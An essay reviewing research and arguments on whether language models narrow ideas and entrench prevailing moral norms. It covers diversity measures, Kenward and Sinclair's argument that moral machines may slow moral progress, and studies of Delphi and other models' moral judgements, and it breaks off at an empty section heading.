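# Whether Learning Systems Reinforce Existing Norms and Crowd Out Novel Solutions

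## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Machine learning programs derive their behaviour from examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by hand. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text and then, usually, from ratings of its answers. Most of this material comes from people, directly or indirectly, and all of it comes from the past. It therefore carries those people's norms, which are a group's shared standards of what is done or ought to be done. A long-running worry is that a system trained on what people now accept may propose only what they already accept, and that if they adopt its proposals, the old norms will grow stronger and people will never consider unfamiliar solutions.

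The popular version of the worry comes from predictive text on phones. Molly Sauter's essay *Instant Recall* (2017), in the online magazine Real Life, describes predictive text as drawing on both a general stock of writing and the user's own messages, so its suggestions push users to be both more generic and more like their past selves. Sauter sums this up as "Those whose past is legible will be exhorted to repeat it." In January 2020 the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow discussed the essay and added its best-known illustration. Someone who once began a message to a partner with "Hey darling" will find that "Hey" now brings up "darling", even when the new message announces a break-up. Doctorow concluded that machine learning is fundamentally conservative.

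Later that year, in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, Doctorow extended the point to systems for hiring, credit and bail, which he expected to repeat the choices of the people before them. He also predicted that no amount of improvement in statistical inference would ever lead to comprehension. That prediction is a separate claim, because a system could repeat old hiring decisions whether or not it comprehends anything. The column dates from 2020, and according to Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, he now expects AI to go on making people's lives easier.

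### How a language model learns

Training runs in stages, each using a different kind of example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole sequence for an open model in *Olmo 3*. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a procedure adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, then on another 100 billion selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions.

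Next, developers collect good answers to many requests and train the model to imitate them. They usually then apply preference tuning, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in its standard form. The model writes several answers to one request, people rank them, and a second model learns to predict the ranking. The developers then adjust the language model to score well with that second model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, the version from before preference tuning. The strength of that penalty considerably affects how much the answers narrow. Another language model can replace the human judges, but it may pass on its own biases.

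When a program can check the outcome, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can reward the model for being right, so the training needs no judgments of taste. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that developers often skip preference tuning in these cases.

### What people do and what they approve of

"Existing norms" can mean what people in a group do, or what most of them approve or disapprove of. McDonald and Crandall (2015), following the psychologist Robert Cialdini, call these descriptive and injunctive norms. The same distinction applies to questions put to a model. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) pairs "who is likely to be selected?" with "who should be selected?" for the same scenario, because a good answer to one may be a bad answer to the other.

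A norm is not quite the same as behaviour or private opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does regardless of what people expect of one another. It also cites landlords who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. A norm can outlive the beliefs that supported it. It can also collapse quickly, as the acceptance of smoking in public did. After such a collapse, a system trained on older text would be out of date.

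Pretraining text mixes reports of what people do with opinions about what they ought to do. Ratings record only acceptability judgements, meaning verdicts by particular people that one answer is acceptable or better than another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on an early preference-tuned model, reports that its ratings came from paid labelers, who followed instructions written by the researchers and judged answers to requests from the company's customers. Neither kind of data records what is actually right. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) makes that point about its own collection of moral judgements, which describe what people think is wrong.

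The wording of the question also changes raters' answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) used 2,000 items in each of four settings, including school meals under a nutrition policy and dogs under an apartment building's pet code. One group of people said whether certain features were present, such as a high sugar content. Another group read the rule banning those features and said whether the item broke it. The two sets of answers should logically agree, but the feature labels produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and online comments. Models trained on the feature labels judged too harshly. People seem more reluctant to report a violation when they know their answer decides whether a rule was broken.

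A model's output can also blend the common with the approved. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, told GPT-4 about an invented hobby, "glubbing", and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, each with a grade. Asked for the average, the model got it about right. Asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers shifted towards the well-graded end. (A companion test on everyday quantities is harder to trust: the model's spontaneous figure for calories in a day averaged 3.7.)

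### Three claims about one planning office

Suppose a town's planning office trains a model on 1,000 past applications to build a house, and the model then suggests designs to new applicants. Of those applications, 900 are for a gabled brick house, and 20 are for each of five other designs, one of which is a courtyard house. Nobody has ever applied to build a house on stilts, although the town lies on a river that floods.

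The applications record what people commonly do. Suppose the office also kept its decisions, and the committee approved 600 of the 900 gabled houses and all 20 courtyard houses. A model that predicts applications will seldom suggest a courtyard house, but one that predicts approval will rate it above a gabled house. The files contain no information about houses on stilts.

The worry about this office contains three claims, which need different evidence.

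**Narrowing** is the claim that the model's proposals cover a small range, which means little without a baseline for comparison. If 90 of every 100 past houses were gabled, a model that proposes a gabled house 90 times in 100 has copied the past, and one that proposes it 99 times has exaggerated the past. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) uses its title phrase only for exaggeration, where output is less varied than the human data for the same task. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, use the base model as the baseline instead. They asked models from eight open families for climate solutions in 64 phrasings, 50 times each, and compared how often each of 48 topics came up before and after the later training stages. They regard this as a cautious comparison, because a base model is already a compressed version of human writing. *The Subjectivity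 of Monoculture* (2026) found that the verdict can change drastically with the baseline and with the set of models and questions compared.

Narrowing may also be good, for example if it eliminates one of the town's rare designs that has no fire escape. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variation in a model's answers depends on the task, since a question about the capital of France has one right answer and a request for story ideas has many.

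**Homogenisation** means that the applicants' own plans become more alike. Narrow proposals from the model don't necessarily cause this, because applicants can ignore them. They can even make plans more varied, since a model that suggests a courtyard only 2 times in 100 will still show one to some people who would never have thought of it. The evidence has to come from people, ideally from comparing applicants who used the model with similar applicants who did not. Sauter gives telegraph code books as an old precedent. They let senders transmit ready-made phrases cheaply, so a sender who couldn't find a phrase with the exact meaning might settle for the nearest one. The essay also includes the example of phones with number pads, which used to suggest "book" when the user meant "cool", and "that's so book" briefly became slang. This example supports both sides, because people adopted a machine's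 suggestion but the resulting expression was new.

**Self-reinforcing narrowing.** The narrower plans become training data or habits, which narrow later plans further. Suppose the model always proposes the gabled house and half of all applicants accept. If the other half keep their old tastes, the gabled share rises from 90 to 95 per cent in the first year and stays there, however often the office retrains the model. If the other half copy whatever the town built the year before, the share rises to 95, then 97.5, then 98.75, approaching 100. A study that compares the town before and after the first year will find the same change in both cases. To distinguish a one-time narrowing from one that reinforces itself, a study has to follow later rounds, which are much harder to observe.

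That is one reason why there is less evidence for the loop. Peter and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, inferred a possible feedback loop from two separate findings, that models lose variety when they train on model output and that people who use models write more alike. Even in theory, these two effects need not form a loop. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that text reused for training grows shallower when authors publish it unfiltered, but can keep its structure when they first filter it for correctness or novelty. A planning committee that rejected designs for repeating the same gable would be a filter of this kind. Chance may also determine which design comes to dominate in such a loop, a possibility studied in the theory of path dependence.

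### Measuring variety

The usual measures cover variety, which is how much the available options differ from one another, but not novelty, which is how much they differ from what existed before. If the office's model spread its suggestions evenly over the six known designs, they would be varied but not novel. If it suggested only stilts, its suggestions would be novel but all the same.

Variety itself has parts. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, adopt a division into the number of kinds, the evenness of the spread across them, and the distance between one kind and another. Entropy covers the number and the evenness. If *p*ᵢ is the share of design *i*, the entropy is

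H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and it expresses, in bits, how uncertain one should be about which design comes next. The town's 1,000 applications score 0.70 bits. An even spread over the same six designs would score 2.58.

Entropy misleads because it depends on how the categories are drawn. Splitting the gabled houses into equal numbers of red brick and yellow brick raises the town's score from 0.70 to 1.60 bits without adding a new idea. The problem is worse with text. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) lists entropy over short word sequences alongside entropy over clusters of meaning, and the word-sequence kind responds to a change in wording as readily as to a change in meaning.

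The other common measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the version that *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) uses, two identical texts are at distance 0, and two texts whose lists point in unrelated directions are at distance 1. The score is the average distance over all pairs of texts.

This average can rise when only the wording changes and the idea stays the same. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions to a mathematics problem used the same approach. They then reworded solutions without changing the method, for instance by writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0. After light rewording, solutions with the same method were further apart than solutions with different methods. Similarly, ten florid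 descriptions of a gabled house could score higher than three plain descriptions, one each of a gabled house, a courtyard house and a house on stilts.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on collections whose variety they had set in advance. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did noticeably worse than several others on real text, and its performance varied with the embedding model. They advise against using it, but much of the existing literature does, including part of the climate study by Peter and colleagues. That study applied it to extracted keywords, which removes some of the noise from phrasing, and its topic counts do not rely on it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) used a set of measures fixed beforehand, a sensible precaution against picking the most favorable one afterwards.

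### Whether a record of the past sets a limit

Learning by predicting past text does not necessarily limit a model to reproducing that text. A program that has learned the rule of addition from examples can add two numbers that never appeared together. A predictive keyboard makes the limit look tighter than it is because it shows only the few most likely words. A program that drew at random from the same predictions would sometimes choose less likely ones.

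The house on stilts has a frequency of 0 in 1,000 in the town's files, so a program that only reproduced those frequencies would never suggest it. A language model that has also read about boathouses, piers and floods might give it a small chance, perhaps 1 in 10,000, and an applicant who asked for something the town had never built would raise that chance a great deal. The difference between very rare and never matters in training because reinforcement learning, as *What Broke & Why* puts it, "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." At 1 in 10,000, an office that samples 100 proposals will almost certainly not see the stilts, while one that samples 100,000 can expect to see them about ten times. Whether any of those ten is selected depends on who or what scores them. A flood simulation might rate them highly, while a committee that had only ever looked at gables might not.

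## The argument that machines built on moral consensus hold back moral change

A committee that had only seen gabled houses might reject a better design, but the harm would be limited to one town. The same caution about right and wrong could do far more harm, because most people once accepted practices, such as slavery, that nearly everyone now condemns. In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argued that machines could slow the next such change in moral views. Kenward is a psychologist and Sinclair a philosopher, and they wrote the paper before ChatGPT's public release.

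Their subject is "moral machines", systems that compute with some representation of human values in order to act morally or to advise people. A fire alarm does good but doesn't qualify. A self-driving car that must choose between hitting three adults and hitting two children does. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders have reasons to give these machines the moral values that most of their users already hold.
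2. People come to rely on the machines for moral decisions and question them less.
3. Norms have improved when a minority persuaded the majority, and such a minority has more trouble reaching people who rely on a machine.
4. Prevailing norms therefore harden, including the bad ones.

This argument differs from the familiar complaint about bias. A hiring program that marks down women breaks a norm that its owners profess, so they can condemn it by their own standards. Kenward and Sinclair worry about a machine that faithfully applies its owners' standards when those standards are wrong. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, goes further and suggests that advanced AI could let those in power lock in their values indefinitely. Kenward and Sinclair assume only that ordinary firms try to please their customers.

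### A standard of progress that builders cannot copy

Anyone who claims that machines hold back moral progress has to define progress. If Kenward and Sinclair could state the right values in full, engineers could program those values into the machines and the problem would disappear. They therefore use a deliberately limited standard, the Minimal Principle of Moral Progress. Under it, a change in a community's values is progress if people then behave in ways that make large-scale catastrophic suffering much less likely, without a corresponding rise in human rights violations.

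Meeting this condition is enough for progress but not necessary, so ending some small cruelty could still count. The principle also differs from act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most welfare, because act utilitarianism gives rights no clear protection. Many sets of values would satisfy the principle. For example, one society might avoid nuclear war out of religious duty and another out of concern for strangers. An engineer could not work out from either case how a self-driving car should steer.

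The principle is less neutral than it looks. Kenward and Sinclair themselves describe human rights as "not uncontroversial", and the principle does not settle how much loss of liberty a given reduction in risk would justify. But they need some standard for judging whether a moral change is an improvement. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) also warns that any fixed choice of morality "freezes a contingent moral snapshot", and says that expecting a stable, universal moral compass from such systems is incoherent. Someone who took this to mean that no morality is better than another could object that machines stop moral change, but not that they stop moral improvement.

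### Whether builders copy prevailing values

Kenward and Sinclair argue that builders can't avoid taking sides by encoding only universal values, because such values are too thin. No agreed account of human rights determines whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, or how a hospital's system should weigh patients with different diseases. Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, proposed a longer list, drawn from what human existence requires: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. Sustainability would at least count against wrecking the climate, but the list still doesn't determine whether the car should protect its passenger or the pedestrian.

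Builders turn to their users for anything more specific. Kenward and Sinclair review research which found that people prefer machines whose moral judgements match their own, and that they trust a system more as it keeps producing the decisions they expect. A firm that wants customers therefore has an incentive to build machines that share its users' moral views. Preference tuning, which rewards a model for answers that raters like, fits this account, but only tests on actual models, such as the moral adviser Delphi, can show how closely their judgements match the norms of their time.

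There is a gap in this step, however, because the values of a machine's users can differ from the consensus of their society. If a firm tailors its product to each user's values, vegans will get advice that suits vegans and hunters will get advice that suits hunters. Each group may then grow more stubborn, but the society will keep all its minorities. Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, describes a similar danger. Tiribelli adopts the theory of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell that large-scale moral progress depends on many people critically examining the moral rules they follow. On this theory, people are likely to do so only where speech is free, no one controls all the means of communication, people see how other societies live, and they expect reasons and not appeals to authority. Tiribelli argues that algorithms that group like-minded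 people together weaken these conditions, and that people then lose the skill of moral criticism. Tiribelli also argues that designers could build the same systems to widen people's contacts. The essay offers no measurements of its own.

It is also unclear whether a machine copies what people do or what they profess. Kenward and Sinclair expect it to reflect how people behave, which they consider worse than what people profess, since "talk is cheap". But a chatbot tuned on raters' verdicts learns from what people say is right, so it may hold its users to a higher standard than they keep.

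### Whether people defer

Kenward and Sinclair used precedents to argue that people might defer to machines on moral questions. Even non-religious Jews sometimes ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma for them, and over-reliance on autopilots has caused accidents. Kenward and Sinclair also suggested that people would have a motive to defer, because a machine that endorsed ordinary behaviour would relieve the discomfort they feel when their actions fall short of their values. They admitted that few machines were making moral decisions in 2021 and that little direct data existed.

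In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in Britain everyday dilemmas along with advice. In one dilemma, a man has promised his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could sell it online for $300. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although participants rated the human as more reliable.

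In a second experiment, 490 people first saw an AI adviser perform either well or absurdly. The absurd version recommended interpretive dance and potted plants for dealing with teammates who weren't doing their share. This earlier performance did not change how much the adviser's later advice influenced them. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, while patently bad reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues concluded that people judge each answer separately and defer whenever the advice seems good enough. Such deference falls short of the culture of giving reasons that Tiribelli considers necessary.

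So people defer to the machine, at least on single answers to other people's small dilemmas. But Kenward and Sinclair's argument requires a lasting habit in which people stop asking whether the machine is right, and these experiments did not test for one.

### Which voices the machine replaces

Kenward and Sinclair argue that if machines reflect the status quo, then to show that they hold back moral change, it is enough to show that people will sometimes listen to a machine when they might have listened to a progressive human. This shows only that machines have a drawback. Machines also replace conventional relatives, priests and newspaper columnists, and people who stop consulting those advisers don't lose contact with reformers. The argument has to compare machines with all the human advisers they replace.

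Suppose that 5 people in 100 think it wrong to eat meat, and that someone discusses the question with ten people picked at random over the years. The chance that at least one of them objects to meat is about 40 per cent. If a machine that always gives the majority's view replaces all ten, the chance of hearing an objection falls to zero. If the machine instead sets out the minority's case in one answer out of ten, without necessarily endorsing it, the chance over ten conversations rises to about 65 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is probably too high for real human advisers, because friends tend to think alike.

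Machines may do better still if they find arguments that nobody has made. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, predict that AI will significantly speed up philosophical progress and compare its possible effect on the field to that of writing. Machines can also tailor an argument to the person hearing it. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, participants gave their main reservation about climate change. Only 15 per cent gave the most common one, that it has natural causes, so a leaflet on natural causes would not have addressed the main reservation of the other 85 per cent.

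A stronger defence of Kenward and Sinclair's argument than the one they gave is that human advisers disagree with one another and each reach only a few people, while a popular model gives much the same advice to everyone. A slight lean towards the majority view would be harmless in one adviser, but in a popular model it would affect a whole society at once. The experiments by Landes and colleagues make this more worrying, because people gave as much weight to advice from a machine as to advice from a philosopher. Reformers have also relied on more than argument, by setting examples and sometimes sacrificing themselves. A chatbot cannot make such sacrifices, but its users can still see the people who do.

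### Frozen accidents and retraining

Kenward and Sinclair use English employment law to explain how a norm could outlast its usefulness. In *Evolution for Our Time*, Deakin (2002) borrowed the term "frozen accident" from biology for a legal feature that made sense under earlier conditions and survived them. Lawyers build new rules on old ones, which makes the old ones hard to remove, and people find justifications for whatever exists. Kenward and Sinclair expect machine morality to preserve outdated norms in the same way, because law and moral machines both issue seemingly objective and definitive judgements about how to behave.

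Deakin's clearest example starts in the 1830s, when judges held that a worker injured through a colleague's carelessness could not make the employer pay, because the worker had implicitly accepted the risk. Late in the century the courts got round this by holding that the bar did not apply if the employer had personally broken a safety statute, so breach of statutory duty became a separate ground for suing. Parliament abolished the original bar in 1948, but by then it was too late to merge the workaround into the general law of negligence. When Deakin wrote, it was still separate and its tests were notoriously unclear.

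The master-and-servant law that Kenward and Sinclair cite has a more mixed history. In the nineteenth century it exposed "servants", roughly manual workers, to fines and imprisonment for breaking a contract. Early social insurance laws adopted the same distinction between manual and other workers, although they had nothing to do with such punishments. New welfare legislation abolished the distinction in the 1940s, so a frozen accident can be undone when lawmakers redraw the categories. Deakin also stressed in a later work, *Juridical Ontology*, that legal concepts are open to revision and can adjust as society changes.

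Parliament took more than a century to remove that bar, and a firm can retrain a model far faster. The firm would also have a reason to do so. If builders follow their customers' values, as Kenward and Sinclair hold, they will update the machine when those values change. The machine would then lag behind opinion without stopping it from changing, and any hardening of opinion would have to come from people no longer hearing dissent. The 1948 case suggests one reply, because a structure that lawyers had built around the old rule survived. An agency might likewise retrain its model but keep the forms, targets and appeal procedures it designed around the old model's outputs.

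Another limit of frequent retraining is that it lets a machine follow opinion but not lead it. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite Kenward and Sinclair and argue that only following opinion tends to reinforce the status quo. They propose that models learn how values have changed and anticipate the next change. To test this, they trained language models on text from each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of those times. They then updated some AI systems to each century's preferences in turn and trained others on preferences forecast from the trend. Systems scored higher the closer they came to the values of later centuries. Under one standard method of preference tuning, the best forecasting system scored 29.5 and the best following system 23.3. Under another, the best following system was slightly ahead, at 31.7 to 31.3.

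Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and concede that their stand-ins reflect historical trends poorly. The text was also almost entirely in English. The scores don't measure moral improvement, because the test gives higher scores for closeness to whatever came later. If the steps were twenty years instead of a hundred, a system that in 1920 predicted the spread of fascism in Europe by 1940 would have scored higher for it.

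### The dilemma over progressive values

If prevailing values are the problem, builders could encode better ones. Kenward and Sinclair raise two objections, one about legitimacy and one about psychology.

A builder who tries to reflect prevailing norms can claim some democratic backing. Many different sets of values would count as progress, so a builder who picks one imposes a private outlook on everyone who uses the machine. The contrast is weaker in practice, because the ratings behind an early OpenAI model came from paid labelers following the company's instructions, not from a public vote. Reformers have no mandate either, but they have to persuade people, who can argue back. This suggests a solution that Kenward and Sinclair do not pursue, which is to have the machine present the minority's case. That requires much less authority than making decisions based on it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary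 debunking and value alignment*, favour a "parliamentary" approach in which, roughly, several moral outlooks share influence over a decision, though someone would still have to decide how much influence each one gets.

The psychological objection is that people may reject a progressive machine. In "do-gooder derogation", people belittle those who seem more moral than they are, especially when they want to ignore the advice or suspect hypocrisy. In "outgroup derogation", they discount the views of people unlike themselves, and sometimes hold the opposite view more strongly as a result. Kenward and Sinclair call non-human agents "in some sense the ultimate outgroup". They knew of no research on how either effect applies to machines that give moral advice, and they expected machines to have only the weakest tools of persuasion, such as giving sensible reasons.

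Later studies give better evidence that people dislike AI moral advisers than that they reject their advice. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found across four studies with 2,604 participants that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human. In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that employees were less likely to follow moral advice from an AI supervisor, but attributed this to employees fearing an AI's judgement less. This is nearly the opposite of do-gooder derogation, in which people resent being judged because they feel the judgement too strongly.

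The prediction that machines would persuade poorly has not held up, and people who dislike a conversation with a chatbot can still move towards its position. Barncard (2024), in *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter*, reports that climate sceptics were disappointed by a chatbot conversation but left it more supportive of the scientific consensus. The shifts in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* were small, and the change in scepticism did not last. On moral questions, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found lasting shifts towards both stricter and more lenient views.

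The dilemma is also in tension with the premise about deference, which is the most serious difficulty for the argument. If people ignore a machine's moral advice, a conservative machine can do little to harden their norms, and if they follow it, a progressive machine could help to change them. Kenward and Sinclair can keep both claims only if people accept advice that matches prevailing norms and resist advice that goes against them. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice moved answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice by 15, which looks like resistance to do-gooders, though people who already leaned towards altruism had less room to move. But the altruistic choice, keeping a promise to one's uncle, was also the conventional one, and participants in the first experiment rated the altruistic advice far more highly. Advice against the norm therefore moved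 people at least as much as advice in favour of it.

### Why the environment is their test case

Kenward and Sinclair chose the environment as their example because continuing to behave as we do now is dangerous. They cite the 2018 estimate by the UN's climate panel that even a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C required emissions to fall by about half within ten years. People are slow to treat the problem as a moral one because the harm seems distant and nobody intends it. Most Europeans say they care about the environment as much as about other people, but they do little to protect it, and small green gestures often make them feel entitled to do more damage elsewhere. A machine built on ordinary behaviour but reputed to be environmentally virtuous could make people feel entitled in the same way.

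*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) partly supports both sides. Its 1,201 participants were already concerned about the climate. Talking to a model that had been given climate knowledge and told to personalise its answers raised their intentions to adopt high-impact behaviour, while talking to an ordinary model did not. A model can therefore push people beyond their habits, but only if someone sets it up to do so. This result rests on stated intentions, which Kenward and Sinclair distrust.

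The argument is weaker where the current norm is good. A machine that slows moral change would also slow moral regress, and few people would object if it made the prohibition of slavery harder to undo. The harm therefore depends on which changes the machine slows, and it is greatest where damage grows while norms stay the same, as with carbon emissions.

Using machines to protect good norms may weaken those norms over time. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which some people are selfish and others cooperate only if their partners do. A moral AI restricts what its user can do, which makes the user's promise to cooperate credible, so conditional cooperators cooperate in return. But selfish people benefit more from this, so conditional cooperators become rarer, and eventually nobody adopts the AI. If people can refuse to deal with one another,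 the AI can sustain cooperation without driving out the conditional cooperators, although in some of the model's outcomes selfish people still become more common.

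## Whether trained models in fact follow the norms of their time

Kenward and Sinclair's first premise, that builders give machines the values most of their users already hold, can be checked against real models. Delphi, released in 2021 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is the simplest to start with because its only purpose is to predict people's moral verdicts.

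### A model trained on a crowd's verdicts

Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a short judgement. For "killing a bear" it returns "it's wrong", for "killing a bear to save a child" it returns "it's okay", and if the aim is to please the child, it returns "it's wrong" again. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, most of them drawn from an existing collection called Social Chemistry. The judges were crowdworkers, people paid for short online tasks, and most were white, educated and American.

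Crowdworkers also marked the test, accepting 92.8 per cent of Delphi's answers to 1,000 situations outside its training data, while GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent. So a model can reproduce a particular crowd's judgements very well, whether or not the crowd is right.

Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with only 0.1 per cent of its training data, about 1,700 of those judgements, which suggests that it had already picked up many of the norms from ordinary text. Further evidence comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which drew moral judgements out of four base models without human supervision, using a method that favours answers consistent with one another. A model would therefore carry moral norms even if its developer never hired a rater.

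The best-known critique of Delphi is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022). They argue that such a model can at best reproduce how one population would have answered at one time. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight comes close to the truth because the ox has a weight, but morality has no such measurement, and the average verdict often just reflects the status quo. In parts of Europe a majority holds anti-Roma views, and a model trained on that majority's verdicts could reproduce them. Like Kenward and Sinclair, Talat and colleagues hold that norms change through dissent. A model that predicts verdicts leaves no room for dissent, and they call the result "populism without democracy".

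They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes opinion, since telling someone that an act is wrong is telling them not to do it. This seems right about how people would use such a system, even if its training was purely descriptive. "Seven in ten American crowdworkers find this rude" would be a description, but "It's rude" omits whose opinion it is and how many of them share it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that the public demonstration received more than four million queries.

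Kenward and Sinclair expected machines to reflect what people do more than what they profess, but Delphi learned something of both, and the wording of the question determined which one its answers reflected. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of these statements, and with 0.2 per cent when the researchers changed "have" to "should have".

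### Whose judgements the models match

The crowd behind Delphi was narrow, and Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, measured how much that mattered. They asked 612 volunteers from around the world to rate the acceptability of 300 situations from Social Chemistry, chosen partly because they might divide opinion. They then calculated the correlation between each demographic group's average ratings and each of three sets of scores: the original labels, Delphi's predictions and GPT-4's answers. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.

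| Where participants had lived longest | Ratings given | Original labels | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 also matched college-educated people and people in their twenties better than most other groups. The low figures at the bottom of the table may partly reflect a shortage of ratings. Latin Americans gave fewer than one rating per situation, and so few ratings can lower a correlation even when people's views agree. But the Baltic group gave half as many and still matched GPT-4 closely, so the shortage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

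Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested 21 models from six firms, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, though newer models have since overtaken these. Each model rated 116 small misdeeds from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong", and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample. The misdeeds are based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For instance, an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty.

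The models ranked the types of misdeed in roughly the same order as the American public did. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the public, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, a pattern the theory associates with political liberals. The largest gap was on loyalty. For almost every firm, the larger and more capable models differed more from the public than the smaller ones did.

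Some of the vignettes described people who were merely unconventional, such as someone who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one. Models from Meta and xAI judged these people at least as severely as the American public did. The other firms' models gave them an average score of about 0, so most of the models were more tolerant of harmless oddity than the public was. This is some evidence against the view that such systems enforce convention for its own sake.

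There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. The human ratings date from 2015 or earlier, so part of the gap may come from changes in the public since then. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found the opposite result on size, with larger models matching people's moral and political values more closely. It also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the identity they attribute to the user. If they do, a survey with no user in it would miss some of what people hear from models.

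Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding irrelevant emotional images or stories shifted judgements by 30 per cent or more in some cases, including cases with an obvious answer. The pattern Kirgis found is more robust than any single answer because it covers many vignettes and models from several firms, but it was measured entirely on one five-point scale.

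### A stronger preference for inaction

A model can also exaggerate a human tendency. People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They asked the models both to advise people and to answer as a participant would. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against the option with the better overall consequences.

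The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest was at stake. When a rule conflicted with consequences, they usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than the people did. Cheung and colleagues found this stronger omission bias again in a second study with 490 participants. In that study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. Such a model may answer "no" both to "should I report my colleague?" and to "should I keep quiet about my colleague?", giving opposite advice depending on how the question is worded.

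Inaction usually leaves things as they are, so an adviser that favours it more than people do could protect existing arrangements even if nobody had trained it on conservative opinions. This argument extrapolates from individual dilemmas to society, and it doesn't always hold, since refusing to take part can be a form of protest.

The exaggeration also appears outside dilemmas. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o showed a larger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. Its later experiments included simulated hiring decisions. A model that exaggerates a prejudice is in one sense less faithful to people than one that copies it, but that does not make it less harmful to job applicants.

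### How developers move a model away from the average

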